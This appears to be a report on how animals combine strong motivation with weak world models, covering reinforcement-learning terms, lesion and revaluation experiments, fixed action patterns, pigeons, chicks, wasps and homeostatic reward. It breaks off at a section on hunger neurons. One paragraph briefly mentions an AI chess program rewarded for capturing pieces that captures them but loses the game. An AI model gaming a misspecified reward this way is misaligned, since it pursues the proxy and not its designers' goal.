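# How animals can have strong motivation and weak world models

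## Evaluation, prediction and what it means to separate them

If an experimenter picks up a desert ant that has found food eight metres from its nest and puts it down beside the nest entrance, the ant runs about eight metres away instead of going in. It runs in the direction that would have taken it home from the food, and searches for the nest there.

Many animals pursue food, mates, safety or a nest with determination while knowing very little about how their surroundings work. Such cases raise the question of how separate evaluation and prediction are in a nervous system. Evaluation means assessing how good or bad an outcome, state or action is. Prediction means anticipating what will happen next, whether or not it matters to the animal. A rat needs both to choose well between two alleys, because it has to expect cheese in the left one and also value cheese. Its nervous system might store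 the expectation and the value separately, or it might combine them so that neither can change without the other.

### Reward, value, policy and world model

The most exact vocabulary for this separation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from the results of its actions. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that starts each step in some state, takes an action, and then receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Reward is the worth of an outcome when it occurs, such as the taste of sugar or the pain of a sting. Value is the total reward expected to follow from a state or an action, with later reward usually counted for less. A maze junction with no food in it has zero reward, but its value is high if there is food around the corner.

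A policy is the rule, innate or learned, that determines the animal's action in each situation. A world model is stored information about how states follow from earlier states and actions, and it must be usable for more than one purpose. A built-in turn towards a scent therefore doesn't count as a world model. The turn works because scents have sources, but an animal with only that wiring can't use this fact for anything else. Only the policy is indispensable, because it alone determines what the animal does. Evolution can produce a good policy in an animal that stores neither values nor a world model.

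One identity joins reward, value and prediction:

Q(s,a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s,a) [ R(s′) + γV(s′) ]

Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, such as turning left at a certain junction. s′ is a state that may come next, and Σ adds up the terms for all such states. P(s′ | s,a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after doing a in s. A table of these probabilities is a world model in its simplest form. R(s′) is the reward on arrival in s′, and V(s′) is the value of being there, meaning the reward still to come if the animal follows its usual policy. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later reward. With γ at 0.9, a pellet three steps from now counts for 0.81 of a pellet on the next step. The identity is a special case of the Bellman equation, the central equation of the field, for tasks in which reward depends only on the state reached.

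On the right-hand side, only R is purely evaluative and only P is purely predictive. V(s′) combines evaluation and prediction because it is made up of the same terms one step later, and so Q combines them too. An animal may learn Q from past reward and keep it as a single stored value, without a record of which outcome produced it. Nobody can recover the rewards and probabilities from that value alone, because a left turn with a high value may lead to a rich food half the time or to a modest one every time. Whether evaluation and prediction are separate in a given animal therefore depends on which of these quantities its nervous system stores, which the identity does not specify.

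The question is also open for AI systems, where it matters in practice. Designers who use reinforcement learning write the reward separately from anything the system will learn about its task. Sutton and Barto advise them to reward only what they want achieved, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them but lose the game. But training may leave the system with a policy or a set of stored values that already combines the designers' goal with the system's knowledge of the task. Rewriting the reward then changes nothing until the system trains again, and the new training may disturb its capability, meaning what it can bring about. A system that kept something like R separate from something like P could apply its old knowledge to a new goal at once.

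### Signs of strong motivation and of a weak world model

We infer motivation from behaviour. A strongly motivated animal keeps trying after its first attempts fail, and it puts up with effort, pain or danger. If something blocks its usual way to an outcome, it tries another. Its effort also depends on its internal state. A hungry animal will cross an obstacle to reach food, for example, while a sated one will not. An internal state like hunger is a drive. It makes a class of outcomes worth pursuing and persists until the animal satisfies it or something else displaces it.

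A reflex can be just as forceful as a motivated action. A puff of air shuts the eyelid every time, but the blink has one form, ends soon after the puff, and serves no need that existed beforehand. *A global framework for a systemic view of brain modeling* (Alexandre, 2021) similarly distinguishes stereotyped Pavlovian responses, such as salivating at a tone that has come before food, from actions learned from their results, which an animal can withhold when its present need is low. The distinction is not sharp, since hunger can strengthen salivation too. The use of varied means to serve one lasting internal state is harder to explain as a reflex than any of the other signs of motivation.

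Persistence alone is ambiguous evidence of strong motivation, because a weak world model can also produce it. An animal that keeps working for food that no longer comes may want the food badly, or it may have no way to detect that the consequences of its actions have changed.

Failure to adjust when consequences change is one of the signs of a weak model. Another is that the animal's behavior depends on very few variables. Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, made ants repeat a familiar route home several times, and the ants' running estimate of the way back kept accumulating even though they had already arrived. Such an estimate can be very accurate under ordinary conditions, but it is weak in that it covers little.

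The remaining sign is the absence of new inferences, such as a shortcut across ground the animal has never crossed. This sign needs careful interpretation, even in animals with a reputation for good maps. In 1946 the psychologist Edward Tolman and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout route and then offered them a fan of new paths, the "sunburst" maze, in which many rats seemed to pick the direct one. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026) is a meta-analysis of 46 experiments, from 12 studies, that tried to repeat this result. Only a few reproduced the main effect. In the others the rats had no preference, or favoured the outermost paths or the ones next to the route they knew. The meta-analysis doesn't undermine the wider case for maps in rats, which rests on other evidence. But the absence of shortcuts in another species is weaker evidence of a poor model than it would be if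 rats took shortcuts reliably.

### Two kinds of separability

Two functions are anatomically separable if they depend on different cells or regions, so that damage or stimulation can affect one without the other. They are computationally separable if they use different stored quantities, so that one can change while the other stays the same. Neither kind of separability implies the other, as two imaginary worms illustrate.

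The first worm feeds in burrows that fork. Cells in the middle of its body store one number for each branch, the amount of sugar found there on past visits. A cluster of cells at the front uses the number to prepare the gut for a meal of that size, which is a prediction. A cluster at the rear uses the same numbers to steer the worm to the branch with the larger one, which is an evaluation. Destroying the front cluster leaves the gut unprepared but the worm still chooses well, while destroying the rear cluster makes the worm turn at random but its gut is still prepared. The two functions are therefore anatomically separate, but they are not computationally separate, because any change to a stored number shifts both the expectation and the preference.

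In the second worm, every nerve cell does both jobs. Each cell contains two substances. The amount of one helps record which food lies down which branch, and the amount of the other helps record how good each food is. The worm chooses by combining the two records, so cutting out cells cannot remove one function and spare the other. But a hormone that acts only on the second substance could make the worm stop valuing sugar overnight. On its next visit, the worm would avoid the sugar branch while still expecting sugar there.

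### Damage, stimulation and the double dissociation

The oldest test of whether two abilities are separable is to damage, silence or stimulate some cells and see which abilities change. One such result proves little. If an injury impairs choice but not anticipation, choice may just be the harder task, and so the first to fail after any injury.

Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage at site A impairs function 1 but spares function 2, and damage at site B does the reverse (*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, 2023). In the textbook example, damage to Broca's area in the frontal lobe impairs speech production, while damage to Wernicke's area, further back, impairs speech comprehension. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (2008) cites a formal proof that two measures that move in opposite directions cannot both rise and fall with a single underlying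 source. Differences in difficulty along one scale therefore cannot fully explain a double dissociation.

A double dissociation does not show that the two functions are independent. The first worm gives a perfect one even though both functions depend on the same number. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) provides a less contrived case, using an artificial neural network, a program made of simple connected units. McClelland and Lupyan explain how it worked in *Commentary on Thomas*. The network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning through forward connections and others that looped back. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the loops and relied less on the forward connections. Damage to the forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, while damage to the loops hurt concrete words more. By the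 usual reasoning, the network should have had one module for abstract words and another for concrete ones, but it had neither.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and traced them to the two tails of an ordinary bell curve of performance. Clinical researchers who pick out the most striking patients from a large number will tend to pick from the tails too. Unlike a damaged program, a living brain also reorganises after injury, and *Systemic neuropsychology* (2026) lists this reorganisation, with its own trade-offs between abilities, among the possible sources of a double dissociation.

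The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering cognitive structure, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. That seems right, and it is milder than the title of Juola and Plunkett's paper. A particular pattern of damage can still be hard to explain with a particular model, but it cannot settle whether evaluation and prediction share a stored quantity.

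### Revaluation and learning without reward

Revaluation experiments test more directly what an animal has stored. The experimenter lowers the value of a food, either by feeding it to a rat until the rat wants no more or by pairing it with illness, and then tests whether the rat still works for it. The experimenter gives no food during the test, so the rat can't learn the action's new value from eating it. A rat that has stored only a value for the action will keep working as before. If the rat stops at once, it must have combined a prediction of which food follows the action with that food's new value.

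Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, checked this reading of the test on 90 people who played two interleaved games online, one for gold coins and one for silver. In each game, a choice led to one picture 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent of the time, and the picture was sometimes followed by a coin. Suppose a coin arrives after the rare picture. Someone who repeats rewarded choices will choose the same again, while someone who uses a model of the game will switch, because the other choice leads to that picture more often. After 200 trials, the players learned that their container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worth nothing. Each choice still cost a cent, and the game no longer displayed results. Players who had relied more on a model cut back more on choices for the worthless coins,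 but the tendency to repeat rewarded choices did not predict how much players cut back.

Gillan and colleagues point out that when behaviour fails to adjust in this test, the cause may be a strong habit, weak planning or a mixture. An animal that fails may therefore have the relevant prediction but not use it.

A classic experiment shows that animals can learn without reward. In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists held that learning consists of strengthening links from stimulus to response. Their favourite analogy, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013), was a telephone switchboard. In 1930 Tolman and his colleague C. H. Honzik tested this idea with three groups of rats in a maze made of T-shaped junctions with dead ends. The first group found food at the goal every day, the second never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on. While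 the fed rats made fewer and fewer wrong turns, the other two groups improved only a little. Once food appeared, the third group soon did as well as the first, and even somewhat better. These rats had learned the layout during the unrewarded days, though their behaviour had given little sign of it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe it as "behaviorally silent".

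Researchers have argued ever since about how much this proves. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to two claims that many of them repeat: that the experiments show beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, and that a map in the head is the only explanation. The small improvement in the unfed groups gives some ground for caution, because getting out of the maze may itself have been a mild reward. The experiment does establish the narrower claim that rats can learn a layout without food at the goal and use that knowledge when food arrives.

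The layout that animals learn also depends on what they did while learning it. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, review an experiment in which some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the future food site, and others explored for as long but left the maze from wherever they happened to be. Both groups later learned faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned fastest. Menezes and colleagues reproduced the difference in a model that stores how often each place tends to follow each other place, without reference to reward. Those frequencies depend on the animal's policy during exploration, and outside the laboratory that policy usually depends partly on past reward.

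Even so, an animal's knowledge can remain useful after its target changes. In another study in their review, rats had to swim to a hidden platform, and some had first been shown the platform in the wrong place. These rats took longer at first than rats new to the pool, but became faster than them soon after learning where the platform really was.

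## Motivated behaviour that ignores its own consequences

The rats in the latent-learning experiments changed their behaviour once they had a reason to, but other animals keep doing things that have stopped working or never worked. A chick will run after food even though its running makes the food move away, and a pigeon will peck at a light even though each peck makes it miss a meal.

Some of these animals probably don't know what their actions do. Others may know but be unable to hold back an innate response, or may see the target in the wrong place and have no way to correct the error. Only ignorance of the consequences is straightforward evidence of a weak world model.

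### Releasing stimuli and fixed action patterns

In the 1930s the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), began developing an account of instinct in which an animal does not need to know the consequences of its behaviour. The animal has an internal readiness for some class of behaviour, such as brooding or courtship, which both men later compared to a fluid building up behind a valve. A releasing stimulus, usually a simple feature like a colour or an outline, opens the valve. The animal then performs a fixed action pattern, a sequence of movements that takes nearly the same form in every member of the species and needs no practice. Changes in readiness explain why a stimulus that triggers a behaviour in the nesting season may have no effect a few months later.

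A standard example comes from *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938). A goose that sees an egg outside her nest stretches out her neck, puts the underside of her bill behind the egg and rolls it back, moving her bill from side to side to keep the egg from veering off. If Lorenz took the egg away while she was reaching for it, she still went through the whole action, according to IntroPsych's *Konrad Lorenz*. Lorenz and Tinbergen concluded that the movement has two components. The pull towards the nest is the fixed action pattern, which runs to its end once it has begun. The sideways steering depends on continuous touch from the egg and stops when the egg is gone.

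The goose's empty pull, in which she continues the retrieval movement after the egg is gone, is weaker evidence for a stored motor program than it looks. Mind Readings' *Fixed Action Pattern* simulates the goose as a control system, which keeps acting to bring something it perceives to a desired value. The simulated goose also continues its movement when the egg suddenly disappears. The real goose does respond to failure, but only later. If the egg slips away, she returns to the nest, sees it still lying outside and starts again. She doesn't need to expect anything to do this, because an egg outside the nest is itself the stimulus that triggers retrieval.

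Biologists have kept only a more modest version of the larger theory. Critics objected that Tinbergen had assumed innateness and that nothing in a nervous system resembled his hydraulic machinery, and he conceded much of this (Beer 2020, *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct*). Lorenz also gave many readers the impression that all behaviour is either innate or learned, which *Ethology* (1964) lists among the early targets of criticism. Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity*, still credit the two men with the idea that genetically determined programs specify heritable behaviours, but look for these programs in circuits that select among actions. Others have looked for the internal readiness in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain.

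If a releasing stimulus consists of only one or two features, an artificial object can exaggerate them beyond anything in the real thing. Ethologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus. An oystercatcher, for example, will try to brood a giant model egg instead of its own.

In the most famous case, male jewel beetles tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw this in September 1981 at Dongara in Western Australia, where males were flying a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females (Crew, *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*). They laid four bottles side by side on open ground, and within 30 minutes two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all and stayed until the experimenters removed them, according to the passages of their 1983 paper quoted in KUNC's *The love that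 dared not speak its name* (2013). One male held on while ants bit his genitals. Gwynne and Rentz thought the brown glass, with its rows of small bumps catching the light, resembled an outsize female's wing cases.

A male beetle that keeps trying to mate with a bottle despite injury is strongly motivated by the usual signs, but he seems unable to register that mating has not taken place. A female would presumably end the encounter eventually, whereas a bottle keeps presenting the features that trigger mating behaviour indefinitely. This is therefore the best candidate so far for an animal simply not knowing the consequences of its behaviour. However, the observation covers only six males on one afternoon, and it leaves open whether a beetle would learn to avoid bottles after encountering a few.

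### Chicks that chase their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested an animal's grasp of consequences by reversing them. He put hungry chicks one at a time in a straight alley with a food cup they already knew. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. Suppose the cup is a distance g away, the chick walks a distance x towards it, and the cup moves k times as far as the chick. The new distance is

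g + (k − 1)x

For 20 control chicks k was ½, so each step towards the cup closed half the usual distance. For 20 experimental chicks k was 2, so each step towards the cup left it one step further away. These chicks could eat only by walking away from the food, which would then catch up with them.

Each chick had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. For half the chicks in each condition, Hershberger moved only the cup. For the rest, he moved everything the chick could see, using a long box that surrounded it. The control chicks reached the food on 99 per cent of trials when the cup moved alone and on 94 per cent when everything moved. The experimental chicks reached it on 35 and 22 per cent, though some of them ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and all four groups succeeded on at least 96 per cent of trials.

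Some of the chicks seem never to have learned that walking away brings the food. When everything moved, half of the experimental chicks could not reach the cup four times in a row, even from 7.6 centimetres away.

All but one of the chicks for which only the cup moved did at some stage succeed on four trials in a row from the furthest starting point. They had learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, then turn and eat. But they got worse as the days passed. They began to turn too early, and once a chick faced the cup, it chased the cup away. Some began walking off while pecking at the wall, then turning suddenly to lunge at the food. The chicks had found a route that worked, but they lost the benefit of it because they could not resist nearby food.

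The best of the experimental chicks, No. 3, indirectly confirms this. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by sidestepping along the alley with its head up, looking at the wall above the cup instead of at the food. When the glitter tape came level with its head, it stopped and bent down to eat. If it had stopped in the wrong place, it saw the cup and chased it like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

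Hershberger explained approach as a feedback loop. The chick selects something to approach, and its legs automatically move in whatever way normally makes that thing look larger. When the effect of walking is reversed, the loop increases the distance instead of reducing it. The chick can choose its target but not the movements that would reach it. On this account, ordinary approach involves no prediction, because the loop only has to respond to the present distance. Hershberger allowed that an animal able to reorganise its own loops could eventually overcome the reversal. His chicks were less than two weeks old and had lived in small cages, in the dark for 55 minutes of every hour, so the experiment is weak evidence of what an adult hen might learn.

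Experiments that alter an animal's eyes rather than its surroundings produce similarly futile behaviour, for a different reason. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry rotated the eyes of frogs and other amphibians by 180 degrees. When their sight recovered, the frogs lunged down at a fly that was above them and forwards at one that was behind. They never corrected the error. Hershberger discounted results of this kind as evidence for his own thesis, because the responses were reflexes and the experimenter had altered the animal's body. The results still matter here because the frogs still wanted flies and still took a small moving object for one, but couldn't adjust the connection between a place on the retina and a direction of movement.

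In the 1950s, the psychologist Eckhard Hess produced a milder version of this effect without surgery. He fitted newly hatched chicks with prism goggles that shifted everything they saw about seven degrees to one side, and he let them peck at a small brass nail set in soft clay, which recorded their aim. Over the next few days the pecks fell closer together, as they did in chicks without prisms, but the cluster stayed to one side of the nail. People who put on such prisms correct their aim within minutes, so this ability does differ between species. But an animal could lack it and still know a good deal about the world.

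### Responses that an animal cannot withhold

Some experiments provide direct evidence that the animal has learned the consequence it appears to ignore. The best studied use a pigeon, a small disc on the wall that lights up, and a feeder below it. In the 1960s, Brown and Jenkins lit the disc just before each delivery of grain, which came whether or not the pigeon pecked. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* reports that 68 of 70 birds pecked the disc at some point in 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40.

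In 1969 David and Harriet Williams used the same procedure, except that a peck turned off the light and cancelled the grain. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that most of the pigeons kept pecking, less than before but enough to lose a significant amount of food. This persistence is called "negative automaintenance".

Schwartz tested whether the pigeons pecked because they found putting out the light rewarding. In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, a peck left the light on but still cancelled the food, and the birds pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons* (1973), one colour of light came before food and another before an electric shock, and a peck would have cancelled either. The pigeons lost food by pecking at the first light, but did not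 peck at the second to avoid the shock. Their pecking depended much more on what the light predicted than on what the peck achieved.

In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams compared two kinds of trial in the same pigeons. On red trials, a peck cancelled the food. On white trials, food came about as often but did not depend on pecking. The birds were sensitive to the difference but kept pecking on red trials, which suggests that they were not simply ignorant of the penalty. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), they also found that brief pecks were insensitive to differences in reward, while longer ones were sensitive. They proposed that brief pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that longer ones depend on their results.

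Lesaint and colleagues built a model that shows how a bird could peck a light even when it can predict that pecking cancels the food. One part of the model learns which states follow from which actions and where the reward is, which allows it to make this prediction. Another part stores a value for each object. The light acquires a high value because it regularly comes before food, and this value raises the score of any action directed at the light. Holding back is not directed at any object, so it gets no such bonus. The model adds the two parts' scores, with a weight for each, and usually takes the action with the highest total. When the objects' values have a heavy weight, the bonus outweighs the correct prediction and the simulated bird pecks.

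The model may also explain a conflict in the evidence. Sanabria and colleagues, using a slightly different procedure, found much less of the harmful pecking than Williams and Williams had. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results mainly by changing the weight, as if Williams and Williams had happened to get more birds that are drawn to the light and Sanabria and colleagues more that go to the feeder. They chose the settings by hand and aimed only to match the general pattern of the data, so this shows only that the explanation could work. The difference in procedure may also have mattered. But every simulated bird that was drawn to the light had the forecast and pecked anyway, so pecking alone doesn't show that a bird lacks the forecast.

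Keller and Marian Breland met the same difficulty outside the laboratory, where they trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for shows and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes a raccoon that learned to pick up a coin and drop it into a metal box for food. When the Brelands then required two coins, the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without letting go. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first they did so briskly. Over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coin on the way, root at it and toss it in the air repeatedly, until a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. One pig no longer got enough to eat in a day. Making the animals hungrier made the problem worse.

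The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the new movements resembled the way each species deals with its natural food. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and pigs root. Their report describes selected failures from a business, with no control groups, so it doesn't show how common the drift is. It does give a rate for one example, in which about 20 per cent of chickens that had to peck a toy capsule off a slide began to drag capsules into the cage and hammer them on the floor. The pigs had done the task quickly and correctly before they began to fail, so they had already learned what would get them fed. It seems likely that, after many pairings with food, the coin came to trigger the same movements as food, and that the pigs could not suppress them.

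Adult humans show a weak form of this behaviour. In *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (2011), Huys, Cools and colleagues had 46 people learn, for small sums of money, which pictured mushrooms to collect and which to reject. The mushrooms later appeared against backgrounds that had been paired with gains or losses in a separate task. Backgrounds paired with gains made people more inclined to move towards a mushroom and less inclined to reject one with an active movement, and backgrounds paired with losses had the opposite effect. This effect does not imply that the participants had no model of the task.

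### The dispute over the digger wasp

The usual example of mindless persistence is the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is below, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous, an experimenter repeated this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical.

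*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to its source and found that the original evidence was mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also found that wasps of the same species in another colony stopped repeating the routine after two or three attempts. He treated these wasps as exceptions. A few decades later, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species, and their wasp dragged the prey straight in after four to seven displacements. A popular biology book of 1931 gave both results in one paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, the engineer from whom Dennett and Hofstadter took the story, seems to have drawn on that paragraph and left out the second half.

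Later tests gave results in between. The Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends saw up to twenty repetitions in one species, and Walter Teschner saw three or four in another. In the most systematic study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann put the prey in fifteen different places for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and dragged the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

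Long repetition does happen, and it was the most common single outcome in Brockmann's study. But it is much weaker evidence of ignorance than the anecdote suggests, because the extra visit has uses and takes little effort for a wasp that has just found her cricket in the wrong place. Brockmann thought that prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards without first preparing the way. Teschner pointed out that some wasps need to go in so that they can turn round, and that a parasite may have got in since the last visit.

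The same insects also store more about the world than the anecdote suggests. The wasps that Baerends studied keep several nests going at once, each with a larva at a different stage. A wasp visits a nest without prey, and the number of caterpillars she then brings depends on the state of the larva and its supplies at that visit. Baerends showed this by moving caterpillars in and out of artificial plaster nests. A single inspection affected a wasp's provisioning for the rest of that day and even the next. The wasps that repeat themselves may be unable to skip a step in one routine, but that doesn't show what else they can do, and Keijzer is right that the general moral shouldn't rest on this story.

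### Tacit knowledge in innate responses

One objection is that even the goose and the beetle do not have weak world models. A releasing stimulus works because of a regularity in the world. Round, smooth objects beside a goose's nest have nearly always been her own eggs, and before beer bottles appeared, shiny brown things of a certain texture on the ground in Western Australia were nearly always female beetles. Natural selection favoured animals whose responses fitted these regularities, so their wiring carries information about the ancestral environment. On this view, the beetle has a perfectly good model that does not cover beer bottles.

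Hershberger's chicks fit this description too. Walking towards something brought it nearer for all their ancestors, and an animal that had to learn this for itself would waste time it might not have. Huys and colleagues regard innate approach and withdrawal in general as a constraint or prior, a starting assumption that makes learning easier because the animal doesn't have to consider every possible response. Some theorems about control systems seem to go further and show that any successful regulator must contain a model of what it regulates, but what they prove depends heavily on what counts as a model.

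Someone who studied the goose's wiring closely enough could work out a fair amount about where eggs are found, but the goose can't. As with the built-in turn towards a scent, her tacit knowledge serves one response, and she can neither correct it when it is wrong nor use it for something else.

A recent experiment on chicks shows that such an assumption can persist despite contrary evidence. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) hatched chicks in darkness and raised them among video displays, so that they controlled everything the birds saw. The chicks imprinted on a virtual object, becoming attached to it and trying to stay near it. For some chicks, the object went behind a screen and was still there when the screen came down. For others, it always reappeared behind a different screen. The second group saw thousands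 of these impossible events in four days and no normal ones. Yet when the object disappeared in the test, both groups spent more time beside the screen it had gone behind, at least for the first 15 to 30 seconds.

Four days of uniformly contrary evidence did not change the chicks' behaviour. Each group had only four chicks, but the effects were large. The behaviour may come from a learning system with a strong built-in bias, or from one that spontaneous activity in the retina trained before the chicks hatched. *Wood's new preprint on object permanence*, a commentary on the study, suggests that the chicks may not be learning at all. A fixed circuit in the brainstem could keep track of where the chick last saw something worth approaching, which would work only in a world where objects stay put.

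The other half of the reply, that the knowledge serves only one purpose, has less direct support. It is easier to show that a goose retrieves eggs in a fixed way than to show that she could never use the same information for something else, such as finding another bird's nest. The claim is safest for the simplest responses. If the beetle has only a link from a shiny brown surface to courtship, it has no separate record of what females look like that other behaviours could use.

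If the beetle's courtship is purely an innate policy, with no stored R or P, the beetle has no evaluation of females that could be lowered while its predictions about them stayed the same. The strength of an innate response can still vary, as it does when a chick has eaten, but the link from stimulus to action does not change.

Wood's chicks learned in a few days which object to stay near, and imprinting can attach a chick to many kinds of object. Their assumption about where a hidden object is was neither learned during those days nor changed by them. This is a modest kind of computational separability in a newly hatched animal, because experience set the chick's target without altering the assumption that helped the chick reach it. However, the experiment tested the assumption only on the object the chick was attached to, and a circuit that tracks only things worth approaching would produce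 the same result.

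## Drives as brain circuits

In Lorenz's model, motivation is like fluid behind a valve, and an animal stops because it has used up its readiness to act, whatever the action has achieved. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a theory in which the results of an action matter more. In his theory, a bodily need such as lack of food produces an unpleasant drive that pushes the animal into activity. The drive falls when the body gets what it lacks, and anything that reduces the drive rewards the action that came before it.

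The British ethologist Robert Hinde objected in 1960 to models that treat motivation as a store of energy. Behaviour often stops because the animal perceives a particular result, even if it has done little to discharge the supposed energy. Calling motivation "energy" also doesn't explain what started the behaviour.

*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews several feeding experiments that conflicted with Hull's theory. Dogs that received all their daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. Rats that could press a bar to send nutrients straight to their stomachs didn't press at all in some studies, and in others they took only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. A taste of saccharin with each infusion made them press, although saccharin alone did not. In the 1960s, researchers also found that an electrode near the side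 of the hypothalamus could make a rat eat, drink or mate, and that rats worked to switch the same electrode on. If drives are unpleasant, the rats should have worked to switch the electrode off.

Many psychologists turned to incentive theories, in which hunger works mainly by making food, and signs of food, more attractive. This explains why rats do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a cue paired with food while they were hungry can later make them eat when they are full. Hunger can be unpleasant in these theories too, but most of the behaviour is not aimed at escaping the unpleasantness.

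### Reward as a return towards a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived drive reduction in a form that can accommodate some of these results. They describe the body's state H as a list of quantities h₁, h₂ and so on, such as glucose, water and temperature. Each quantity has a set point, hᵢ*, the level at which the body works best. Drive is the distance between the present state and the set point:

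D(H) = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If an outcome such as a meal changes the body's state by an amount K, its reward is the resulting reduction in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and the animal is short only of water. Drive is then the square of the shortage. For an animal six units short, a drink of three units reduces drive from 36 to 9, so its reward is 27. For an animal three units short, the same drink has a reward of 9. For an animal with no shortage, the reward is −9, because the drink takes it past the set point. If the animal three units short of water is also three units short of food, the reward of the drink falls from 9 to about 3.7. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect to the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

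The definition links reward to survival only if the animal discounts later rewards. Without discounting, each intermediate value of the drive is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An animal that nearly froze and then warmed back up would earn as much as one that stayed warm throughout. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with a discount factor below 1, the policy that earns the most discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of distances from the set point.

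To use the formula, an animal needs a set point and some information about how an outcome will affect its body. Water takes many minutes to reach the blood, so an animal that has just swallowed cannot measure K directly. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the animal uses an estimate, K̂, based on taste, smell and the feel of food or drink in the mouth. The reward at the time of swallowing is then D(H) − D(H + K̂), and the body's state changes later by the true amount, K.

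The paper supports this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and through a tube to the stomach in the other. The first group soon switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough, but the second group never switched. When the experimenter divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, regardless of how much went to each. Water in the stomach satisfied thirst but did not teach the animals to peck for it, as the model predicts if K̂ is zero for water that the animal can't taste.

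On this account, saccharin attracts animals because its sweetness leads them to overestimate its effect on the body. This is probably too simple, because some of Berridge's rats worked a little for food they could not taste. Their estimates may draw on signals from the gut as well as the mouth.

Animals can also learn estimates from cues that come well before the outcome. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, a distinctive cue came before a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had been responding to the cue by correcting in advance for the ethanol's effect.

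In the identity at the start of this report, R was the purely evaluative term, but Keramati and Gutkin's formula shows that R can contain a small prediction. The set point determines which bodily states are good, and K̂ is a forecast of how a particular food or drink will change the body. Either could change without the other in the formula, but that doesn't show that a brain stores them separately.

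### Hunger neurons

Researchers have since found cells that perform much of the function Hull attributed to drive. The best known are the AgRP neurons, which lie at the base of the hypothalamus and are named after agouti-related peptide, a signalling molecule they release. Fasting makes them more active, and so does ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger.

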